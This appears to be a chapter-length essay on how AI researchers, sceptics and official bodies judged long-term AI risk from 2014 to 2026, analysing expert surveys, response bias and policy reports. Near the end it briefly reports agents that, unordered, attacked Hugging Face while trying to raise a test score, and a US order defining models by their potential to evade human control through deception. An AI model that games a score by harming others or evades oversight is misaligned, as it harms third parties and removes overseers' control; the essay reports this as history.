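Stuart Russell was among those who answered Etzioni's poll. He chose "more than 25 years", and Etzioni then used his answer as evidence that experts like Russell saw no threat. In November 2016 Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in the same magazine. Etzioni held that a date more than 25 years away was too distant to matter. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by this standard, Bostrom did not believe in the threat either, since he thought the experts he had surveyed gave too little weight to late dates.

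Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Müller and Bostrom had asked about harm and Etzioni had not, and that more than half of the most-cited authors who replied to Müller and Bostrom had put at least a 15% chance on the two bad outcomes combined. This is a fair summary, but it describes about 15 people, and one of the two outcomes, "on balance bad", covers much milder harm than extinction. Dafoe and Russell also suggested that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have said that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. That would also have been an overstatement, because experts can expect something without thinking it inevitable.

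Etzioni had also complained that gloomy predictions leave out AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell compared this to telling nuclear engineers not to study meltdowns because nuclear power might one day be cheap. The comparison shows that studying a danger doesn't mean ignoring the benefits, but it doesn't help decide how much of a field's effort should go into studying it.

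In a rejoinder dated 2 November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had already accepted a private apology. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work and thought that a recent White House report on AI had eased that problem. He still maintained that claims about risk should rest on data and that his article had offered "unique data", but he did not answer the objection that the data were about dates rather than risk. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining disagreements.

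### Was the problem worth working on yet?

Dafoe also co-authored an earlier survey with better questions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of machine-learning researchers from May and June 2016. The team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the field's two leading conferences, NIPS and ICML, and 352 replied (21%). Respondents read an excerpt from Russell's 2014 comment on why highly advanced AI might be dangerous, and then judged it.

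When asked whether Russell's argument pointed to an important problem, 11% of respondents said it was not a real problem and 19% said it was not an important one. Another 31% called it moderately important, 34% important, and 5% among the most important problems in the field. So 70% considered it at least moderately important. The respondents had read only Russell's side, which may have raised that figure a little.

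The next question was how valuable it was to work on this problem now, compared with other problems in the field:

- Much less valuable: 22%
- Less valuable: 41%
- As valuable: 28%
- More valuable: 7%
- Much more valuable: 1.4%

The best survey evidence in the sceptics' favour is that 63% of these researchers thought working on the problem was less valuable than the alternatives. Ng had said in 2015 that such work was not productive yet. But 70% also considered the problem at least moderately important. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third must have thought the problem important but work on it less valuable than the alternatives. Summaries such as "experts see no threat" and "experts are worried" don't describe this group accurately.

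A researcher could also rank a problem as less valuable to work on than most and still think too few people were studying it. In the same survey, 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising AI's risks, and only 12% wanted less. That question covered safety research in general, so some respondents may have had more ordinary failures in mind than Russell did.

Grace and colleagues found more support for the sceptics on how fast AI would improve after reaching human level. Half of the respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong. The typical respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at everything within two years of reaching that level.

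The survey's combined forecast gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2061. Grace and colleagues had set a higher bar than Müller and Bostrom, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's easier definition in early 2017, but the median dates were still 2061 among 200 AI authors and 2065 among 101 robotics experts. He also surveyed 548 readers of a news site, whose median was 2039. The sceptics were therefore right that people outside the field expected human-level AI much sooner than people inside it.

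The forecast that gave a 50% chance by 2061 also gave a 10% chance by 2025, so the long wait researchers expected was far from certain.

### Who did not answer, and how the question was put

All these surveys share a weakness, because people who find the subject silly have a good reason not to reply. When Müller and Bostrom invited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, he refused and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". They then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. Two of these were from most-cited authors, who expected human-level AI earlier than their colleagues did, but three replies are too few to draw conclusions from.

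Grace and colleagues tried to prevent the problem in 2016 by leaving the subject out of their invitation and paying people who completed the survey. They also compared 406 people who had responded with 399 who had not. Those who had not responded had been in the field longer, about 11 years compared with 9, and had more citations. Among those who did respond, neither seniority nor citations predicted the date someone gave for human-level AI, but forecasts differed widely by where people had taken their first degree. The combined forecast was 30 years for those who had studied in Asia and 74 years for those who had studied in North America.

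Some researchers would still count as worried even after correcting for a large response bias. In the discussion thread *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered a later survey in which about 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as unworried ones, and s is the worried share of the replies, then the worried share of the whole field is s / (s + 3(1 − s)). This reduces the 40% to about 18%, which Christiano rounded to 20%. The same correction reduces the 70% who thought in 2016 that Russell's problem mattered to 44%. The factor of three is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the true ratio.

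How researchers recruit respondents can have a much larger effect than this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a talk on AI risk at Harvard gave a median probability of about 50% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before the talk began. AI researchers who were asked a very similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%.

The wording of a question can also move the answer by decades. In 2016, respondents forecast that machines would do every task in 45 years but every job in 122 years, although a job is little more than a set of tasks. In 2023, respondents asked to name the year in which the chance would reach 50% gave dates 17 years away, while those asked to give the chance for set years gave answers that implied 34 years. A single date from any of these surveys is therefore a weak basis for an argument. Changes between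 surveys with the same wording are more informative.

### How opinion has moved since

Grace and others repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly the same questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts published the 2024 survey in September 2026, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports it.

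| Survey taken in | People analysed | Even chance of machines doing every task | Even chance of machines doing every job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Researchers' forecast of when AI would be able to do every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in the months around the release of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier the year after. At the end of 2024 researchers thought human-level AI was about 18 years away, well within the 25 years that Etzioni had treated as the limit of what anyone could foresee.

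Researchers' estimates of the danger rose later. In 2023 their median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the average was 16.2%. In 2024 the median was 10% and the average 18.3%. The average better shows how far views had shifted, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small change of opinion can double the median. Across three wordings of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. If worried researchers had again been three times as likely to reply, the true share would be about 26%.

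Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, was one of roughly 20,000 people invited to take the survey in 2023, but declined after reading it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", that some required respondents to assume that human-level AI would be built, and that few respondents would have done a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. Grace replied that it was worth knowing whether most researchers thought the risk was a real concern, and that at least one survey should include the question.

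Dietterich's objection about assumptions applies to the question on whether human-level AI would turn out well or badly, but not to the question that produced the 5%, which asked about "future AI advances" in general. His point about careful analysis is stronger, because a quick guess at the chance of an unprecedented event is evidence of how worried someone is, but only weak evidence of the chance itself. His refusal is also a small example of the bias Christiano was trying to estimate, since the results are missing a prominent doubter's view.

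Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In 2024, 72% wanted more safety research, but respondents were split almost evenly over how fast AI should develop, with 34% preferring a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

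Researchers also still ranked other dangers higher. In 2024, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. People who had complained in 2016 that the subject drew too much attention could reasonably cite that 3%. The figure is consistent with the 10% median, because a person can take a small chance of disaster seriously and still worry more about something more likely.

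### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. He emailed 1,090 people and heard from 111 (10%), mostly academics, with a few industry engineers and AI safety researchers. He found two clusters of opinion. One group saw AI as a tool that its users could always switch off, and tended to think the risks were overstated. The other saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop drives of its own, and tended to want more caution.

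The arguments of 2014 to 2017 still had supporters. Of Field's respondents, 42% agreed that human-level AI was "too far away to be worth worrying about", 37% that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 19% must have agreed with both this statement and the one about human-level AI being too far away, since 42% and 77% add up to 119%. Some of them may have been thinking of catastrophes that could happen without human-level AI. Others may have felt, like many respondents to the 2016 survey, that the problem was real but not urgent.

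Field also found that 63% of his respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and that the least concerned people were the least familiar with such ideas. Familiarity might make people worry, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about the subject. About one in eleven respondents were safety researchers, which would also strengthen the link. Still, the finding suggests that many experts who dismissed Bostrom's argument were unfamiliar with one of its two central claims.

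### How good were the forecasts?

Experts who build a technology may be poor at predicting when it will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that nobody can have a track record of predicting human-level AI, because it has not yet arrived. But the researchers surveyed in 2016 also forecast narrower achievements, and some of the dates they gave have passed.

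The researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted some advances too late and others too early. They expected AI to write high-scoring high-school history essays by about 2026, but chatbots were doing so by 2023. They also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but no robot did. Later respondents gave later dates than the 2016 group for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared, even though they gave an earlier date for AI being able to do every human task.

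In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked AI researchers a question similar to Etzioni's. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 12.7% of respondents put superintelligence more than 25 years away, compared with 67.5% of the AAAI fellows in his survey ten years earlier. The poll had 103 respondents, who were not necessarily senior, so the size of the change is very uncertain. More than half of the respondents also thought that human-level AI still needed a fundamental breakthrough, as Ng and Brooks had argued.

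### Bengio and Hinton change their minds

Two of the best-known researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, took positions broadly in line with the surveys. Both had signed the mild open letter of January 2015, but neither was campaigning about extinction in those years. Bengio said that month that AI research might run into a wall. Early in 2016 he told MIT Technology Review that some people were grossly overestimating the progress so far and that a great deal of science remained to be done.

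Hinton was gloomier, but he also thought there was plenty of time. In Khatchadourian's New Yorker profile of Bostrom, he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070 and thought that political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he continued his research, Hinton admitted that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". If he gave Etzioni the same date a few months later, he was one of the 54 fellows who ticked "more than 25 years", and he too gave that answer despite his fears about AI.

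In May 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. He told the New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. In interviews that spring he said that language models stored far more knowledge than any one person with far fewer connections than a brain, which suggested that their way of learning might be better. He also said that many copies of a model could immediately share what each had learned, which people cannot do. Later in May he and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

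Bengio has given a similar reason. In a talk quoted by International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he said that he and others had expected AI to take decades or even centuries, but that it might now be only a few years away. According to the same article, he is most worried by systems that act rather than only answer questions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had pointed to the shift towards such systems.

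Hinton and Bengio mainly changed their view of how soon advanced AI might arrive. That counts against sceptics who argued only that it was far off, because two people who understood neural networks as well as anyone were surprised by how quickly the networks improved. It is weaker evidence against the arguments about motives and correction. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for the same line of research, saw the same progress and was not persuaded by the warnings.

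In 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that experts' disagreements about AI's future come less from technical knowledge than from different assumptions about how technology changes over time. It cites Hinton, who said that temperament explained why some researchers were optimists and others pessimists, and that he himself was "mildly depressed".

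## How did professional bodies and governments word their position?

Between 2015 and 2017, professional bodies, governments and their advisers took roughly the same position as many of the surveyed researchers, who thought long-term AI risk was a real problem but not an urgent one. Five of their texts say that AI poses no imminent threat to humanity, that its present problems come first, and that the distant danger deserves some study. Sceptics helped write two of the five. But people who worried about long-term risk also gave evidence to governments, and AI researchers had been saying much the same thing as the five texts since 2009.

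### Five texts, one formula

In October 2015 Thomas Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, and Eric Horvitz, a former president, published an opinion piece, Communications of the ACM's *Rise of Concerns About AI*. They asked computer scientists to keep investigating how people might lose control of AI, even if the risks seemed "very small and far in the future". But they thought it mattered more for researchers to concentrate on five nearer risks:

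- errors in AI software;
- cyberattacks, for example by someone who tampers with a system's training data;
- the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, in which a machine follows a badly worded instruction to the letter;
- confused handovers, as when a pilot suddenly has to take over from an autopilot;
- effects on jobs and the distribution of wealth.

The Sorcerer's Apprentice problem is hard to classify as a near-term or distant risk. Dietterich and Horvitz illustrated it with a self-driving car told to get to the airport quickly, as Torres later did, and observed that many stories of runaway superintelligence are variations on the same theme. They wanted machines to work out what people intend and to ask when in doubt, much as Russell later proposed for his coffee robot. They also pointed out that a system in charge of weapons or financial markets "would not need to be particularly intelligent"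 to be dangerous. They doubted that an intelligence explosion was compatible with the known limits on learning algorithms, but still wanted deeper study of how people might lose control of a superintelligence, even temporarily.

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) appoints a panel every five years to assess the field. The first panel, which had seventeen members and was chaired by Peter Stone of the University of Texas, published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* in September 2016. The report covers eight areas of life in a typical North American city, such as transport and health care, and leaves out military uses. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". They wrote that nobody had built a machine with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" and that nobody was likely to in the near future.

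That finding depends on the word "imminent". Bostrom had not claimed that the danger was imminent, and Russell said he agreed with the panel's sentence, according to a 2016 press article that the website gotcha! reposted. The panel went much further in its overview, writing that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Its study covered the years up to 2030, which is a weak basis for a claim about what anyone could ever build. In the 2016 article, Max Tegmark called the claim controversial and said that some AI researchers considered it too pessimistic.

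The panel also worried that if society met AI mainly with "fear and suspicion", it would slow the technology or drive it underground, delaying work on making it safe. "Inappropriate regulatory activity would be a tragic mistake," the panel wrote. But it also wanted every level of government to acquire technical expertise in AI, and more public and private money for research on fairness, security and privacy.

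The White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2016. The report described general-purpose AI as decades away, as Conditt (2016) noted in *US Government getting serious about artificial intelligence in newly released report*. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that government should do nearly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears are justified: deal with today's risks to safety, security and privacy, and fund research on the longer term.

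This argument is attractive because people can accept it without deciding who is right. It works well for research on reliability, which is useful either way, but less well for precautions that are useful only if the fears are justified, such as planning what a government would do if a company were about to build a system it could not control.

The officials also wanted AI systems to be "governable" and to stay "consistent with human values and aspirations", in a passage quoted by the Washington privacy group EPIC in *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). This wording was compatible with the January 2015 open letter. President Obama combined the two attitudes in an interview with Wired. He said that "most people aren't spending a lot of time right now worrying about singularity" because they were worrying about their jobs, the World Economic Forum (2016)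 reported. But he saw "some prudence" in thinking about benchmarks that would show general intelligence developing, according to MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

White House officials had written that many people compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, thought a better comparison was the appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He guessed that the officials knew they were understating AI's impact and did so to avoid alarming the public.

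In Britain, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* on 12 October 2016. The committee's interim chair, Tania Mathias, said that AI had some way to go before it resembled the robots of "Star Wars", and that existing systems had narrow roles such as recognising speech or playing Go. In a statement quoted in Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*, she said it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations", but that careful scrutiny of AI's ethical, legal and social effects had to begin at once. According to the Oxford Martin School (2016), the MPs particularly wanted AI systems to be transparent, unbiased and accountable. HSF Kramer's *Back to the future* (2016) reported that they also proposed a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to develop principles for governing AI.

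The law professor Ryan Calo, a member of the Stanford panel, showed the least patience with the warnings in the five texts. His 2017 *Artificial Intelligence Policy* guided policymakers through questions such as justice, the use of force, privacy and jobs, and discussed the "AI apocalypse" only at the end. He wrote that nothing in the research literature suggested that AI could model "the intelligence of a lower mammal in full" (quoted in Stanford CIS's *Sorry Elon Musk, machines will not win*). He still thought that any risk to humanity would justify some thought and debate.

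| Text | On the danger | What comes first | What to do about the long term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietterich and Horvitz, October 2015 | "very small and far in the future" | Software errors, cyberattacks, literal obedience, handovers, jobs | Deeper study, then safety practices if the risk proves significant |
| AI100, September 2016 | No "imminent threat" | Fairness, security, privacy, sharing the gains | Reassess AI every five years |
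| White House, October 2016 | General-purpose AI is decades away | Present safety, security and privacy | Fund research and watch for signs of progress |
| House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, October 2016 | AI still far from science fiction, in its chair's words | Transparency, bias, accountability, skills | A standing commission |
| Calo, 2017 | Not a threat in the foreseeable future | Justice, force, safety, privacy, jobs | Some thought, but not too much |

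*How five official and professional texts treated long-term AI risk.*

### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

All five texts put present problems first. Some sceptics went further and argued that warnings about extinction made those problems harder to solve. Kate Crawford, who studied the social effects of AI at Microsoft, made this argument in a June 2016 New York Times article that the Stanford panel cited. She called the worry about superintelligence a distraction from discrimination that was already happening. One of her examples was software American courts used to predict who would commit another crime. Journalists at ProPublica had found that the software wrongly marked black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white ones.

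The philosopher Don Howard said people could better spend their "intelligence and moral energies" on the problems of autonomous weapons, predictive policing, unemployment and surveillance. He also objected that every innovation carries a tiny risk of some unimagined catastrophe, so it is absurd to plan around such risks. This is a fair objection to worries that rest on imagination alone, but it does not address the specific reasons Bostrom had given for expecting trouble.

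Calo stated the position most carefully. He treated how much attention to give a remote but terrible danger as a difficult policy question in its own right. He worried that too much attention to extinction could lead policymakers to neglect present harms and could discourage people from funding research on those harms.

The distraction argument depends on whether warnings take attention from Crawford's subjects or from subjects unrelated to AI, not just on attention being limited. Suppose a legislature would hold four hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. If alarm about extinction leads it to hold two more, present harms still get four. If hearings on extinction replace two of the four, present harms get only two.

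People who worried about long-term risk replied that the two kinds of work often overlap. Dietterich and Horvitz had described a reckless taxi and a runaway superintelligence as examples of the same problem, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was largely a list of such cases. The two kinds of work did not always compete for the same money either, since Musk would probably not have spent his $10 million on checking court software for racial bias. But the overlap is limited, because a court program can do exactly what its makers wanted and still treat defendants unjustly, which research on off switches would not fix.

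Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the distraction argument in experiments published in 2025. They showed news headlines to 10,800 people. Headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about catastrophe makes the public worry less about present harms. It is weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time for hearings however many risks worry them.

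Warnings of long-term risk do not seem to have distracted governments in 2016. The MPs concentrated on skills, bias and accountability. Two months after its first report, the White House published a second, on automation and jobs, which called for "aggressive policy action" to help workers harmed by automation. Calo could reply that policymakers focused on these subjects partly because people like him and Crawford had pressed them to.

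### Did the sceptics shape the wording?

The Stanford report is the best-documented case of influence because its seventeen authors included three sceptics, Rodney Brooks, Oren Etzioni and Calo. Brooks and Etzioni had both published essays against the warnings in late 2014, about a year before the panel began work. The panel's remark about machines without "goals and intent" resembles Brooks's point about volition and Etzioni's about autonomy. One of them may have suggested it, but the report does not identify who drafted which sentence, and fourteen other people also signed it. The panel thanked Barbara Grosz, who chaired the committee overseeing the study, for mediating between "two large, very passionate committees", so agreement may have been difficult.

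Horvitz may have done more than any of the three to spread the formula. He proposed AI100 and sat on the committee that gave the panel its task. In December 2016 he showed the "no cause for concern" sentence in a slide presentation, *100 year study on AI* (2016), under the heading "On Concerns with 'Rise of the Machines'". He doubted that AI presented great risks, but he had signed the January 2015 letter and had set up the century-long study partly because he took the long-term questions seriously.

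The formula also seems to be older than the pushback. AI100 grew out of a panel on long-term AI futures that Horvitz had organised for the AAAI in 2008 and 2009. In their 2009 report, the panel's chairs described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control, and complained that the public dwelt on radical outcomes. They also thought more research on preventing unexpected behaviour would be valuable. The report therefore contained every part of the formula five years before Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon. The sceptics of 2014 to 2017 and the official texts probably drew on the same settled opinion within the profession.

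The White House consulted both sides. Calo's university hosted one of its public workshops in 2016, and Crawford helped organise another. MIRI also sent comments. The officials discussed the research problems from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in their report, according to MIRI, and cited a MIRI paper on the record of famous AI predictions. They used material from people worried about long-term risk to reach a conclusion most sceptics would have welcomed.

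In Britain, the known records show the involvement of groups worried about long-term AI risk more clearly than that of their critics. The AI researcher Stephen Muggleton appeared before the MPs for the AAAI. The list of written evidence in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) includes a joint submission from four organisations that studied extreme risks, among them Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that the MPs cited evidence from Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of Bostrom's colleagues. These groups evidently had a hearing, though the citation does not show that they persuaded the MPs.

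The evidence that ITIF had influence is weaker. The Stanford panel's warnings about fear and regulation read much like Atkinson's report of three months earlier, and Brooks was involved in both. But the panel had started work before ITIF gave its award, and many computer scientists disliked the idea of regulation independently of any think tank.

The people involved also belonged to a small circle. Terah Lyons, who worked on the White House report, later ran the Partnership on AI, an industry group that Horvitz had helped to found. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) lists her alongside Grosz on the steering committee of a project that began within AI100. People who meet this often can end up using the same phrases without having persuaded one another.

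### Institutions that took the long term more seriously

Researchers and companies worked on long-term risk despite the calm official wording. In April 2016 the journal *Nature* warned that machines better than people at everything "could self-improve beyond our control", as quoted in Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence*. Russell announced his Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in Berkeley while the press was reporting on the Stanford panel.

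The Partnership on AI took no clear side on superintelligence. Amazon, Facebook, Google, its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced it in September 2016, with Horvitz and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman as its first co-chairs. They promised research on making AI safe, fair and trustworthy, and said little about extinction. An investment newsletter described the group's panel at a White House conference that October as another attempt to "ease fears of a coming robot revolution" (Wall Street Daily's *White House Prepares for Rise of the Machines* (2016)). Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about superintelligence, but both men's institutes joined the Partnership in May 2017.

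The Asilomar principles did take a position. The Future of Life Institute drew them up in January 2017 at a conference in Asilomar, California, where the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier. The organisers kept only principles that at least 90% of the participants supported, which left 23. Most concern ordinary matters such as privacy, transparency and shared prosperity, but two of them go further than any of the five official texts:

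- **Capability caution.** Since there is no consensus, people should avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities".
- **Risks.** People must plan for the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", with an effort that matches their expected impact.

The first principle contradicts the Stanford panel's remark that superhuman robots were probably impossible. The second ties the size of the effort to the probability of harm multiplied by its severity, much as Soares had done on the ITIF panel. The participants had chosen to attend a conference on beneficial AI, so their 90% agreement doesn't measure opinion across the whole field. Still, LeCun was among the speakers, and California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, which put the worried side's wording, rather than the sceptics', into an official text.

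By 2016, DeepMind and OpenAI both employed safety researchers. In June 2017 a team from both companies trained a simulated robot to do a backflip without writing down what a backflip was. A person repeatedly watched two short clips of the robot and chose the one that looked better. The training needed about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour. The team wanted a way to give machines goals that are hard to specify, a problem Bostrom had raised. Companies later used the same approach to make chatbots more helpful and less offensive, so this long-term research also helped with present problems.

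### Musk and Zuckerberg, July 2017

The best-known dispute of these years was about regulation. Speaking to the US governors on 15 July 2017, Musk argued that governments usually regulate an industry only after many bad things have happened and the public has protested, and that this would be too late for AI. Governor Doug Ducey of Arizona was surprised that Musk wanted rules before anyone knew what they were dealing with. Musk replied that a regulator's first job would be to learn about the technology, but this did not address Brooks's objection that nobody could say what such rules should forbid.

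Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, responded on 23 July in a live question-and-answer video. He said he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and called doing so "pretty irresponsible". He expected AI to prevent car accidents and improve the diagnosis of disease, and thought that arguing for slowing it down meant arguing against those benefits. Two days later, Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "pretty limited".

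Zuckerberg and Musk mostly didn't address each other's arguments. Zuckerberg was right that delay does harm, because people die in crashes that safer cars would have prevented. This is a reason to oppose rules that hold up those cars, but hardly a reason to oppose a regulator that begins by gathering information. Musk replied with an insult, which gave nobody a reason to share his fear, and neither man said what evidence would change his mind.

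Others used the quarrel to repeat the distraction argument. In Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots Distracts from Our Real AI Problems*, an extract from a press article, Calo found it interesting to hear Musk talk about AI killing people "when a person died in a car he built that was self-driving". The remark is unkind, but it is relevant because regulators could already study that death and act on it. It does not show that Musk was wrong about future systems. In August, Musk tweeted that AI carried "vastly more risk" than North Korea, and journalists again turned to Calo for the opposite view.

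### What the same bodies wrote later

The second AI100 panel, in 2021, still emphasized present harms but sounded more worried about them. Stanford HAI's *New Report Assesses Progress and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* describes a "renewed urgency" about dangers such as discrimination by algorithms and deliberate deception. In 2024 Horvitz, who had put near-term risks first in 2015, published *Now, Later, and Lasting*, a list of ten priorities for AI, with Stone and two other leaders of the project. They noted a growing divide between people focused on the short term and those focused on the long term, and considered both critically important.

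Governments also changed their wording after ChatGPT appeared. In August 2023 the successor to the Commons committee listed twelve challenges in governing AI, beginning with bias and ending with an "existential challenge". That October President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to share their safety tests with the government. The order defined these models partly by their potential to evade human control through deception, although in 2016 the White House had wanted such concerns to have little effect on policy. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

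The third AI100 panel, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, published its report on 10 November 2026. The report differs most sharply from the first panel's 2016 report in how it treats science fiction. The first panel had dismissed the "frightening, futurist portrayals" of AI in films and novels as fictional. The third wrote that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", according to the list of its main points in Smith (2026), *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*. That sentence does not endorse Bostrom's scenario, since faked voices and automated hacking also used to be science fiction. But the panel singled out cybersecurity as an area where powerful AI systems might cause real-world harm. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) includes the July attack on Hugging Face in its account of the report and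 notes that nobody had ordered the agents to carry it out.

The attack also bears on two of the first panel's judgements. The panel thought machines were unlikely to have long-term goals of their own soon, which is consistent with METR's finding in June 2026 that it knew of no agents seeking lasting power outside artificial scenarios. The panel also thought AI systems were unlikely, in the near term, to "autonomously choose to inflict harm on people". That judgement has held up less well, though the agents harmed a company while trying to improve a test score, and the panel was probably thinking of something more violent.

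The first panel wrongly expected AI to advance gradually, "not in sudden, unexpected jumps", and each application to need years of specialised research. A single language model now does many of the jobs that the panel treated as separate. The third panel admitted that few people had predicted, even five years earlier, where AI would be in 2026. When Wooldridge presented the report at Stanford on 18 November, he asked why "the field's own insiders underestimated" how far existing methods would go if developers simply made the systems larger (Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026)).

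The order of priorities has changed much less than the tone. Most of the twelve main points Smith lists are about issues such as investment, war, faked evidence, the concentration of power in a few companies and the public's lack of a say. The point about science fiction ends with a call for "ever more attention" to existing ethical concerns.

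## Who counted as an expert, and whose interests were at stake?

Many sceptics told officials and journalists to take advice on long-term AI risk from the people who build AI. Brooks said in July 2017 that those giving the warnings did not work in AI. Others had been making the same point since January 2015, when Gates joined Musk and Hawking in voicing concern. Within days, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) contrasted the three men with "genuine A.I. researchers". In May the writer Ramez Naam, who had worked at Microsoft, wrote on Marginal Revolution that as far as he knew none of the three had done substantial work on AI. In *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with leading researchers, Ford (2018) still wrote that none of the very prominent people who had spoken out were "actual AI experts".

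The argument from credentials combines three claims:

- The people who warn about AI do not build it.
- The people who build AI are not worried.
- People who build a technology are the best judges of what it will become.

Musk, Gates, Hawking and Bostrom did not build AI, and neither did several of the sceptics. Pinker is a psychologist, Shermer published a magazine, Atkinson ran a think tank, and Zuckerberg employed AI researchers but was not one himself. Anyone who ignored the first four for that reason would have to ignore these sceptics too. Other sceptics, including Brooks, Ng, LeCun and Etzioni, did have credentials in AI. How much weight their opinions deserve depends on whether their colleagues agreed with them and whether building AI helps people predict its future.

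### Galanos on "expanding experts"

Vassilis Galanos, who studies the sociology of technology, researched the complaint about credentials in a 2019 paper, *Exploring expanding expertise*. Galanos used the term "expanding experts" for people of undoubted expertise in one field who make public statements about another. *Exploring expanding expertise* chronicles such statements in the press between 2014 and 2018 and traces their effect on government policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos concluded that these commentators had shaped the picture of AI as an existential threat while AI experts were largely absent from the debate. The paper recommends that governments bring AI experts into policymaking, and that researchers look into the networks between the famous commentators and the origins of the institutes that study future risks.

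In the 2019 talk *AI hype and experts*, Galanos called the data in Bostrom's book suspicious "in terms of expertise". Etzioni had made a similar complaint about Bostrom's surveys. The criticism affects the dates in the book much more than its argument about goals, which does not use survey data.

Musk and Hawking probably helped to put long-term AI risk on the agenda, but the White House and a House of Lords committee both then set it aside. The White House discussed superintelligence in 2016 and concluded that it should have little effect on policy. In April 2018 the Lords committee wrote that AI's real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature", a passage that The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* quoted to complain about it. A chronology can show that officials took up a subject after famous people raised it, but it is weaker evidence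 that those people persuaded them.

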